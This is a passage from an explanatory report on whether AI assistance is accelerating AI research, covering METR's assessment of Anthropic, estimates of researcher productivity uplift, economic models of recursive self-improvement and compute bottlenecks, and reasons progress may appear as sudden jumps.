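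Progress on Epoch AI's fourth measure, the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, did not speed up, which is reason for some caution. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, though it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks for a similar reason, and it notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models have little left to gain on them.

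Revenue is a possible check from outside the benchmarks, since customers pay for what models do in practice. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. Combined growth could rise like this without any company speeding up, because the fastest-growing company becomes a larger part of the total. OpenAI has been growing at 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic at about 10x. Suppose Anthropic starts with a tenth of the total and grows at a steady 10x, while OpenAI has the rest and grows at a steady 3.5x. The total then grows 4.2x in the first year, 5.1x in the second and 6.6x in the third.

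A slow start may also exaggerate Anthropic's later rise. Brinsa mentions that the company progressed relatively slowly before late 2025. If a typical company gained 10 points a year throughout, while Anthropic gained 8 a year before October 2025 and 15.2 a year after, Anthropic's rate would have risen 1.9-fold but would be only about 1.5 times the typical company's. A company that has fallen behind can also adopt methods its competitors have already found, which is easier than finding new ones. This explanation fits the figure of 1.4 more naturally than the other alternatives do, and it would reduce the acceleration without removing it.

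Finally, Anthropic had money at stake. It invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest offering ever, according to Chan and Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast. METR depended on Anthropic for its data, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

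However, Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, Anthropic stated this with less certainty in the private version, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic would have rounded up if it wanted to impress investors, but it also had a reason to round down, because a doubling is close to a threshold in its own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning line.

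On the public evidence, none of these alternatives explains the whole acceleration, but several together could explain a good part of it. METR's 80% is best read as the opinion of people who have seen more than anyone else outside the company.

### How much more individual staff get done

If AI assistance is making capabilities grow faster, Anthropic's researchers and engineers should be getting much more done. Anthropic has published several figures that suggest they are. The best known is that Claude writes 80% of the company's merged code, but this is probably the least useful figure because it shows who wrote the code rather than whether staff finished their work any faster.

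The amount of code is more informative. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has estimated what this implies for research output. Kwa says the estimate is a personal opinion and that others at METR disagree with it.

The simplest version assumes that a researcher's output depends on code and on other work, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. If coding used to take a share β of the researcher's time and the amount of code rises by a factor of M, total output rises by a factor of M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8x. This assumes that AI doesn't help with the other half of the job.

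Kwa's estimate of the uplift depends little on whether extra code is useful without more of everything else, because researchers can adjust how they spend their time. Kwa tests this with a more general formula, in which code and other work can be anything from complements, like left and right shoes, to substitutes, like butter and margarine. If the two are fairly strong complements, researchers respond to faster coding by spending more time on other work. They then code for only 17% of their time, so they must write code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much. The hours freed by faster coding still bring the uplift to about 2.75x. If code and other work are close substitutes, researchers spend 95% of their time coding and need to be only 4.2 times as fast, for an uplift of 3.07x.

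An eightfold rise in code means that either the extra code has some value of its own or people are writing code that isn't worth writing. If coding and other work were perfect complements, so that more code was worth nothing without an equal increase in other work, a sensible researcher who once split the day evenly between them could at most double the amount of code, even if coding became instantaneous.

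The argument is more sensitive to β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa uses 50%, roughly the median of what people consider reasonable when asked, but acknowledges substantial uncertainty about it. In the simple formula, the uplift falls to 2x if β is a third, since the cube root of 8 is 2, and to about 1.7x if β is a quarter.

Lines of code may also have become a worse measure of useful code. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines for comparable tasks when they could use AI, though the margin of error was wide. If the same ratio holds at Anthropic, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold. Kwa also adjusts for the likelihood that AI speeds up routine code more than important code, and gets an uplift of between 1.84x and 2.08x. Longer code is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because output per person was 2.5 times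 the baseline in late 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of the code, and then more than tripled by the second quarter of 2026.

People also use AI for work they would never have bothered to do by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include making a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one check. Some staff may also do more coding with AI than their research needs because they enjoy it. After weighing all this, Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5x from coding agents alone.

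Anthropic's staff report larger effects. In a March 2026 survey, their median estimate was that AI had raised their output fourfold. By October, in informal emoji-reaction polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

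### METR's trials with software developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. They listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers recorded how long each task took. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

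An error of the same proportion would reduce a reported 4x uplift to about 2.7x. There is no particular reason to expect the same proportion at Anthropic, whose staff have far more practice with much better models. The trial does show that people can sincerely report a speed-up that did not happen, which is a good reason to prefer measured output to surveys.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. An 18% reduction is also modest, equivalent to working about 1.2 times as fast.

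METR does not trust these numbers, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. Leaving out such tasks makes the measured effect small even if the real one is large. Agents also made time harder to record, because developers worked on something else while they waited. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimate, but the data are only weak evidence of how much larger.

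The trials and the Anthropic figures are compatible. The trials covered outside developers working on their own projects with the tools of 2025. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code came later and with stronger models, but the company had no comparison group doing the same work without AI. No experiment has yet measured how much AI raises the productivity of researchers at a frontier company.

### From faster coding to faster progress

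One researcher METR interviewed said that when testing an idea meant a day or two of coding, staff left some ideas untested, and that with AI they test many more. How much this speeds up progress depends on how valuable the extra experiments are. Researchers who can run only a few experiments will usually pick the most promising, so the ones they used to skip were probably weaker on average. A reader who replied to Kwa described something similar in product development, where the team now tests more ideas at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before.

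Other steps may not have sped up at all. An experiment that takes an afternoon to write may still take days to run, and someone still has to interpret the result. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can check it. In April 2026, it said the gains were concentrated in engineering work rather than research judgement, and estimated that the overall effect was well short of a doubling.

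As a rough estimate, Greenblatt's formula implies that Kwa's 2.5x uplift makes software progress about 1.7 times as fast (2.5^0.55) if experiment compute stays the same. If chips and software progress used to contribute equally to capability growth, and only software progress sped up, capabilities would grow about 1.3 times as fast as before.

This is well below METR's main estimate, though within the range it found under other assumptions. Several things could explain the difference. Kwa's figure relies on code from the spring and leaves out help with non-coding work, while METR's covers the year to October. Anthropic may have given its researchers more chips, as Tadepalli argues, and it has hired more people. Or the uplift may actually have reached about 12x, as staff report, which is close to Cotra's rough estimate of the uplift now needed to double overall progress.

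## Can the speed-up feed on itself?

AI assistance speeds up research, faster research produces better models, and better models give more assistance. Whether this loop accelerates or fades depends mainly on how quickly improvements become harder to find and how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. Economists have only rough estimates of both, and these are compatible with either outcome.

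### Why doubling progress takes about ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on METR's Anthropic assessment, uses the estimated doubling of progress at Anthropic to infer how much faster AI made the company's researchers.

Call the old pace of growth in effective compute 1, and let s be the share that came from better methods. Training compute is growing as before, so it still contributes 1 − s. For the total to reach 2, methods must now contribute 1 + s. They used to contribute s, so they must improve

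(1 + s) / s = 1 + 1/s

times as fast. If methods used to supply half of all progress, they must improve 3 times as fast. If they supplied two thirds, the figure is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute keeps growing only at its old rate, a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Greenblatt's formula gives labour an exponent of 0.55, which lowers the requirement slightly, to about 3.5 to 7.4 times.

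That is the uplift needed at the start, and it has to keep growing because a company that improves its methods faster also uses up the easy improvements faster. Suppose that better methods used to triple effective compute each year, and that sustaining this required research effort (labour and experiment compute combined) to triple each year too. Now methods start improving twice as fast, which takes a fourfold labour uplift. After six months, they are √3, or about 1.7, times better than they would have been at the old pace. The next improvements are harder by the same factor, so keeping the new pace requires research effort to rise by a further factor of 1.7. If only labour can supply that increase, labour must rise by another factor of 3, which brings the uplift to 12x.

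Cotra's own guess is about 10x, though substantially more or less is plausible. In the example, the figure is sensitive to how long the acceleration has lasted. After a full year at double speed, the required uplift would be 36x, three times what Anthropic's staff report. If the acceleration has lasted that long, either the difficulty of finding ideas is rising more slowly than in the example, or the company has also given its researchers more chips, as Tadepalli argues.

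A tenfold uplift is also a larger gain than a tenfold increase in staff. Ten people get less done in a day than one person does in ten days, because they have to coordinate and they duplicate each other's work. Cotra imagines every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched this speed-up by hiring any number of people. Kwa (2026) estimated the same quantity at 2.5x from the amount of code, but only for coding agents.

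### A model of the loop

Cotra expects the uplift to grow as models improve. To work out whether such gains build on each other, economists use an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe invention in general. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to AI. Let A be the level of software, measured by how much research AI systems can do with a given amount of computing, and let E be research effort. Then

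growth rate of A = θ × E^λ / A^β

The constant θ only sets the overall speed. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one moment. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers working in parallel make progress twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The larger β is, the more each gain slows the next.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so E is proportional to A. Substituting A for E makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). Each improvement therefore speeds up the next one if λ is larger than β, and slows it down if λ is smaller.

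Economists usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, with the threshold at r = 1. They call the ratio the returns to research effort, and it is the number of times software doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort.

If λ is 0.5 and r is 1.25, then β is 0.4 and the growth rate is proportional to A^0.1. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or 1.07, so the next doubling takes 0.93 times as long. If r is instead 0.8, then β is 0.625, the exponent is −0.125, and each doubling takes 1.09 times as long as the one before. The table shows the cumulative effect if the first doubling takes six months.

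| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.09 | 91 months |
| 1 | 1.00 | 60 months |
| 1.25 | 0.93 | 45 months |

With r = 1.25, the doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings would fit into about seven and a half years. This is the "singularity" in Epoch AI's title. Real software would reach some limit first. The table also shows that progress need not speed up abruptly once the threshold is passed. In this example, software efficiency has to double ten times, to about a thousand times its starting level, before the pace of progress doubles. A larger r or a larger λ would make the acceleration happen sooner.

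### Estimates of r

The best data on r come from computer chess. Stockfish is a strong open-source chess program, and its developers estimate how much playing strength each update adds. Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement, and measured research effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 1.12, which spans the threshold.

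Epoch AI also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming (finding the best way to allocate limited resources) and SAT solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles). All four central estimates were above 1, but not significantly. Epoch AI had only one output figure for each field, the average growth in efficiency over several years, and used the number of people publishing relevant papers as the input. The vision and reinforcement-learning data also measure how much computing or experience a system needs for training, while the model depends on how much computing a trained system needs to do research.

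Returns look much lower in the economy as a whole. Epoch AI cites a 2020 study that put r at about 0.32 for the United States, and got 0.25 when it repeated the calculation. If AI research resembled the average industry, a loop that ran on software alone would fade quickly. Software has improved unusually fast, but this may be partly because hardware was improving at a similar rate, which let programmers try more ambitious ideas. If so, some of the progress that these estimates attribute to researchers was due to better chips.

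Researchers who disagree about whether AI progress could run away have both found that software progress does not accelerate by itself while research effort stays fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of past software progress and cites two sources for this conclusion: Ege Erdil's work with Epoch AI, and a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research nonprofit Forethought. Davidson takes the possibility of runaway progress seriously, while Erdil, co-founder of the startup Mechanize, doubts that automating research would be enough to cause it. Past discoveries do not make new ones easy enough to find for progress to accelerate with fixed effort, so any self-sustaining acceleration has to come from AI adding to the research effort.

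### A test for research that people still share

Epoch AI's model assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham, who works at METR, and eight other economists ask what a self-sustaining acceleration would require today, while people still do part of the research. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems are enough to make capabilities grow faster and faster without growth in staff or chips. This is a much stronger condition than the doubling METR estimated at Anthropic, where both staff and chips have been growing.

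The condition multiplies the strength of each link in the loop:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better software) > 1

For the first link, they estimate that software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. At that return, research effort must double each time software efficiency doubles, or progress will slow. For the third link, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points. To keep progress from slowing, each 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

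Nobody has measured the second link well. The economists estimate it roughly from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI on engineering tasks. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had raised their output fourfold. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, the rise would have had to be roughly tenfold.

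The economists think 4x is very likely an overestimate. It also measures only people's work, while research effort includes experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, four times the labour gives only twice the research effort, or about 4.4% per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The threefold figure for software progress comes from a 2024 study of pretraining. Anson Ho's newer best guess for all software progress is tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and an estimate of 9% would exceed it. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs have been growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

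An average since early 2025 can also hide a recent rise. Each new generation of models seems to help researchers more than the last. The economists point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, and Anthropic's staff reported a much larger uplift in October than in March.

In a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Cunningham described the calibration as "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". That seems right, because although the calculation makes it somewhat more likely that the loop was still below the threshold in spring 2026, changing one poorly known input is enough to reverse the answer.

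### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that AI could do a great deal of thinking at low cost, but they disagree about how much of it a company could use without more chips. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Erdil says that automating research effort is useful but won't "by itself" drive enormous progress. Davidson calls limited compute the strongest objection to a software-driven explosion. Erdil also said in the Transformer article that models were very far from doing fairly simple software engineering alone. That is no longer true, but the argument about compute does not depend on that claim.

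Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily a company can replace one input with another. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour and companies respond by using 2% more computing per worker, the elasticity is 2. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. An elasticity of exactly 1 gives the formula Cotra uses, in which labour and compute are each raised to a fixed power.

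In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what each case means for a loop running on a fixed stock of chips.

| Elasticity | What happens as AI adds labour | What runaway growth requires |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Labour can take the place of experiments | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1, inputs equally important | Doubling labour raises research effort by about 1.4 times | r above 2 |
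| Below 1 | Research effort approaches a ceiling set by the chips | Ideas that get easier to find as software improves |

The middle row matters for Cotra's calculation. If labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, a loop without additional chips needs an r above 2, well above the chess estimate. In the bottom row, the loop needs a condition that studies of past software progress have not found.

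But a ceiling can be very high. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay by Davidson, considers an elasticity of about 0.83, which makes labour and compute mild complements. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If the two inputs have equal weight, the ceiling for an elasticity σ is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), so an elasticity of 0.5 would limit the speed-up to 2-fold. People who agree that compute is a bottleneck can therefore disagree about whether it would stop the loop almost at once or only after a period of extremely fast progress.

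Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over that decade computing became much cheaper compared with researchers' wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it.

When Whitfill and Wu measured computing in raw operations, the elasticity was 2.58. Computing was becoming cheaper relative to researchers, and companies were spending a larger share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace researchers. When the two economists instead counted experiments of nearly frontier size, the elasticity was −0.10. Frontier models had grown so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, even though each operation became cheaper. By this measure, companies were spending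 a growing share on an input whose price was rising, which suggests that they could not replace it with labour. The model does not allow an elasticity below zero, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is worthless without more experiments.

The same spending records therefore support both sides, depending on whether researchers need computing operations or large experiments. The records are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Josh You of Epoch AI has since estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. Assuming a constant ratio also means that the number of frontier-sized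 experiments a company could run never changes in the data, and the second calculation is about that number. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages are estimates from job postings.

Without good data, people argue from how research works. Better researchers can design experiments more carefully, drop weak ideas earlier and learn more from small models, all of which saves computing. But a promising idea eventually has to work at full size. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most computing to find and validate.

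*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* supports the same conclusion, because it found that the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. If the best methods help only in ever larger runs, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could discover excellent methods and be unable to benefit from them. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they knew that larger runs were coming. If no new chips had been on the way, they would have had a reason to look for methods that work at the present size.

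Anthropic's newest internal models continue the steeper trend, so no bottleneck has yet shown up in the published scores, but compute could still be holding research back. If Cotra is right that it took about ten times the labour to double progress, most of the extra labour is already going to waste for lack of other inputs. Because Anthropic redacted METR's details on bottlenecks, outsiders can't tell whether researchers were waiting for chips.

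### Easy gains, data and money

A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and Cunningham and colleagues show how this can produce a temporary "growth spurt". By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only a step that makes up half the cost of training, the total cost can fall by at most half. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If a kernel uses a chip at 50% of its potential, research can make it at most twice as fast.

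The easiest parts to improve are probably those where a computer can check the result using little computing power, such as making a trained model run faster. Testing a new architecture takes far more. A company's software could therefore improve faster and faster on measures that matter for AI research, while its models gain little in fields where good work is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could still spread if, for instance, an AI system trying to raise benchmark scores found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

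Data could also slow the loop. Transformer reports that Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects the need for real-world data to greatly limit the speed-up, because a model can reason perfectly from wrong assumptions. Erdil finds this persuasive. Davidson is less convinced in the case of AI research, because AI companies produce much of the relevant data whenever their staff do research. Better filtering of pretraining data seems to be a one-time gain, but AI systems could help build reinforcement-learning environments for much longer.

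All these limits are weaker when the stock of chips grows, as it does in practice. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and more chips allow more experiments and larger training runs. Epoch AI considers accelerating growth much easier to reach when hardware and software improve together than when only software improves. This wider loop is slower because it requires building data centres, and it can run into obstacles unrelated to research. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

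## Why might gains arrive as a sudden jump rather than a steady climb?

Even if research speeds up smoothly, its results may arrive in jumps, because companies train, test and release models at intervals. Removing the last slow step in research, or making one large discovery, could make capabilities themselves rise abruptly. Saving up many small improvements for one training run also produces a model that is much better than the last, although the average pace of progress stays the same. Releasing models late, or giving no partial credit on tests, can make steady progress look sudden.

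### Improvements that wait for the next training run

A company can't add a better architecture or a new mixture of pretraining data to a model it has already trained. The improvement has to wait for the next large run, along with everything else researchers find in the meantime. Ten improvements, each equivalent to training with 1.15x the compute, combine to 1.15¹⁰, or about 4x.

Automated research would make these steps larger. Suppose researchers find one such improvement a month and start a large run every ten months. If AI triples the rate of discovery and the runs stay ten months apart, each new model contains thirty improvements instead of ten, which together multiply effective compute by about 66 (1.15³⁰). On a capability index that rises by a roughly fixed amount for each doubling of effective compute, the step between models becomes three times as large.

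This arithmetic overstates the gain, because improvements often overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured several changes separately, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer and better ways of adjusting the parameters. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9x as efficient. If the ten improvements in the example overlapped to the same degree, their combined gain would be about 2.6x instead of 4x.

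More frequent training also makes the steps smaller. Todd notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Claude Mythos Preview two months after that. Companies can also improve post-training between large runs, which spreads out some of the gains. Their researchers should be less surprised than outsiders by the steps that remain, since they can test a combination of changes on smaller models first.

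### The last slow step

Amdahl's law implies that automating the last part of a job can increase its overall speed more than automating most of the earlier parts. Suppose AI does 90% of research work 100 times as fast, while the other 10% stays at human speed. The work then takes 0.9/100 + 0.1 = 0.109 of the original time, so research as a whole is about 9 times as fast. If AI then does the remaining 10% 100 times as fast too, research as a whole becomes 100 times as fast.

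| Share of the work done 100 times as fast | Speed of the whole |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

A company that went from 9 to 100 times the old pace would do in one month what had recently taken it about eleven months. People outside the company would probably see a jump, though strictly it is an acceleration, because the faster pace lasts.

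Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, where an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it enters the codebase. Anthropic estimates that such automated reviews would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. If the last slow step in AI research is human review, a company could get its largest speed-up by removing that step.

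But the last tenth may not disappear all at once. In an early essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that researchers will delegate whatever they productively can to each generation of models, so the speed-up will begin long before AI can do everything and build over many generations. Cotra leaves open how sudden this would feel. In the table, going from 90% to 99% already makes research more than five times as fast, so a few generations could bring a very large change. But if the slow tenth is spent waiting for experiments on a limited number of chips, more AI labour won't remove it, and research can never become more than 10 times as fast.

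### Models that the public has not seen

Companies use their new models before they release them. Anthropic surveyed its staff about their work with Mythos Preview in March 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. The gap was longer for Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) recorded its observations of that model on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release on 9 November.

The same delay hides more progress when progress is faster. If a company gains 15 points a year on a capability index, a seven-week delay leaves the public about 2 points behind. At 30 points a year, the public is about 4 points behind. A company may also keep some models entirely for its own use. Outsiders then see only some of its models and may mistake steady progress for a sudden jump.

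Mythos Preview can look like a single jump or the start of a faster trend, depending on which later models are considered. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the document it published about that model's abilities and safety) fits a straight line through the scores of the company's earlier frontier models, rising by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, is only about 1 point above it, which suggests a single jump. But the later internal models that Mowshowitz points to make Mythos Preview's lead look like the start of a faster trend.

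Before the internal models' scores were public, Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large. A company can't keep making increases of that size, so such a jump mostly brings future gains forward. In the model's system card, Anthropic said it had interviewed the people involved and credited the gains it could identify to human research, with no significant help from AI. It did not publish the details. If Anthropic is right, a company that uses AI heavily can still have a jump that AI did not cause.

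### Tests that reward only complete success

Suppose a task has 50 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes occur independently. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 0.95⁵⁰, or 8%, of its attempts. At 99% per step, it will complete 61%. The next table shows what happens if the error rate halves with each new model.

| Errors per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
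| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 53% |
| 0.6% | 73% |

The improvement per step is regular, but a person who saw only the right-hand column would think the ability had appeared suddenly around the third model. Real agents can also notice a mistake and go back, so one that repairs most of its errors will do much better than this formula predicts. Learning to repair errors could itself raise the score quickly.

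Researchers argued at length about this effect under the name "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) used the term for abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no short arithmetic problems right, and scores began to rise sharply only at about 13 billion parameters.

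Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. An arithmetic answer with one wrong digit scored zero, the same as a completely wrong answer. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved smoothly with size. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The researchers also made abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

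*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, and then they began to improve. The threshold remained even with scores that give partial credit. Scoring therefore explains many of the early examples of sudden jumps, but probably not all.

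A sudden jump in a score can matter even when the underlying trend is smooth, because many tasks are worth little until someone completes them. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how aeroplanes steadily became faster and flew further without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, since none could fly that far without stopping. When one finally did in 1919, its average speed was about four times that of the fastest liner. The record jumped after years of gradual progress, and the jump reflected a real change in what was possible, which would eventually benefit passengers.

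Mythos Preview's cybersecurity results showed a similar contrast. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps of one multi-step test, yet its score on a Microsoft security benchmark was almost exactly what the earlier trend predicted. Scoring can also hide a jump. Epoch AI explains that many of the benchmarks people used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had little room left for higher scores. Newer and harder tests showed that Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw.

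### ARC-AGI-3

One of the steepest recent rises was on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup. Mowshowitz reported 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

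The causes are not public. The models may have improved steadily at some underlying skill until they could complete whole environments, as in the 50-step example. The companies may have trained their models on similar puzzles, or found a better way of teaching them to explore. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so the software around a model can account for much of its score. Two companies reached high scores in the same month, so a secret discovery at just one of them is a less likely explanation.

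The rise from under 1% is a jump on one test and doesn't imply an equally large jump in general ability. A new test has no earlier trend for comparison, and its designers usually choose tasks that current models fail. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, a far smaller change over much of the same period.

### A single large discovery

A new idea can also be worth more than years of small improvements. The atomic bomb is the clearest historical case. Grace compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of each. Over about a thousand years, that figure rose from around 0.5 to 2. In 1945 it reached about 4,500. The bomb drew on a source of energy physicists had only recently discovered. It also needed a minimum mass of material to work, so a weak early version was hard to build.

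On a popular view, AI could improve suddenly when researchers find the missing piece of intelligence. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes this as a key insight that takes AI from "mere brute-force pattern matchers" to human level or beyond, with no gradual progress in between. Nobody has shown that such an insight exists. There is better evidence that a few discoveries account for most of the progress in pretraining. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that methods became about 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The move from the LSTM to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

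Both changes help more in larger training runs. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77x at 2017 scale, and extrapolating to 2023 scale gives 352x, even for an early version of the Transformer. According to the study, some methods of this kind might even make small models worse while improving large ones. AI agents that run thousands of small-scale tests could discard such a method every time. If a company then tried it in a full-sized run, the whole benefit would arrive at once.

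The Transformer's advantage emerged more gradually, growing as training runs grew over several years. The 352x figure is also extrapolated a long way from models with at most 29 million parameters, so small errors in the fitted trend would change it a lot.

Reasoning models are a more recent example. The same study cites an estimate that the switch to them was equivalent to as much as a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute, or about a year of software progress by Ho's best guess. Epoch AI found that progress has also been faster since they arrived, so a large discovery can begin a period of faster progress, especially if researchers need time to learn how to use it.

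### The case for continuity

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, made the best-known argument against a sudden leap in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from being useful to transforming the world. Christiano expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even that would be fast by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now.

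The argument for a steady climb is that someone will build a very powerful AI system before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. When many people are trying to build something valuable, they usually manage a worse version first, and that version will already be changing the economy and speeding up research. Systems that are mediocre at AI research should likewise come before one that is excellent at it. The record so far fits this fairly well, because coding agents were speeding up parts of the work long before they could do all of it.

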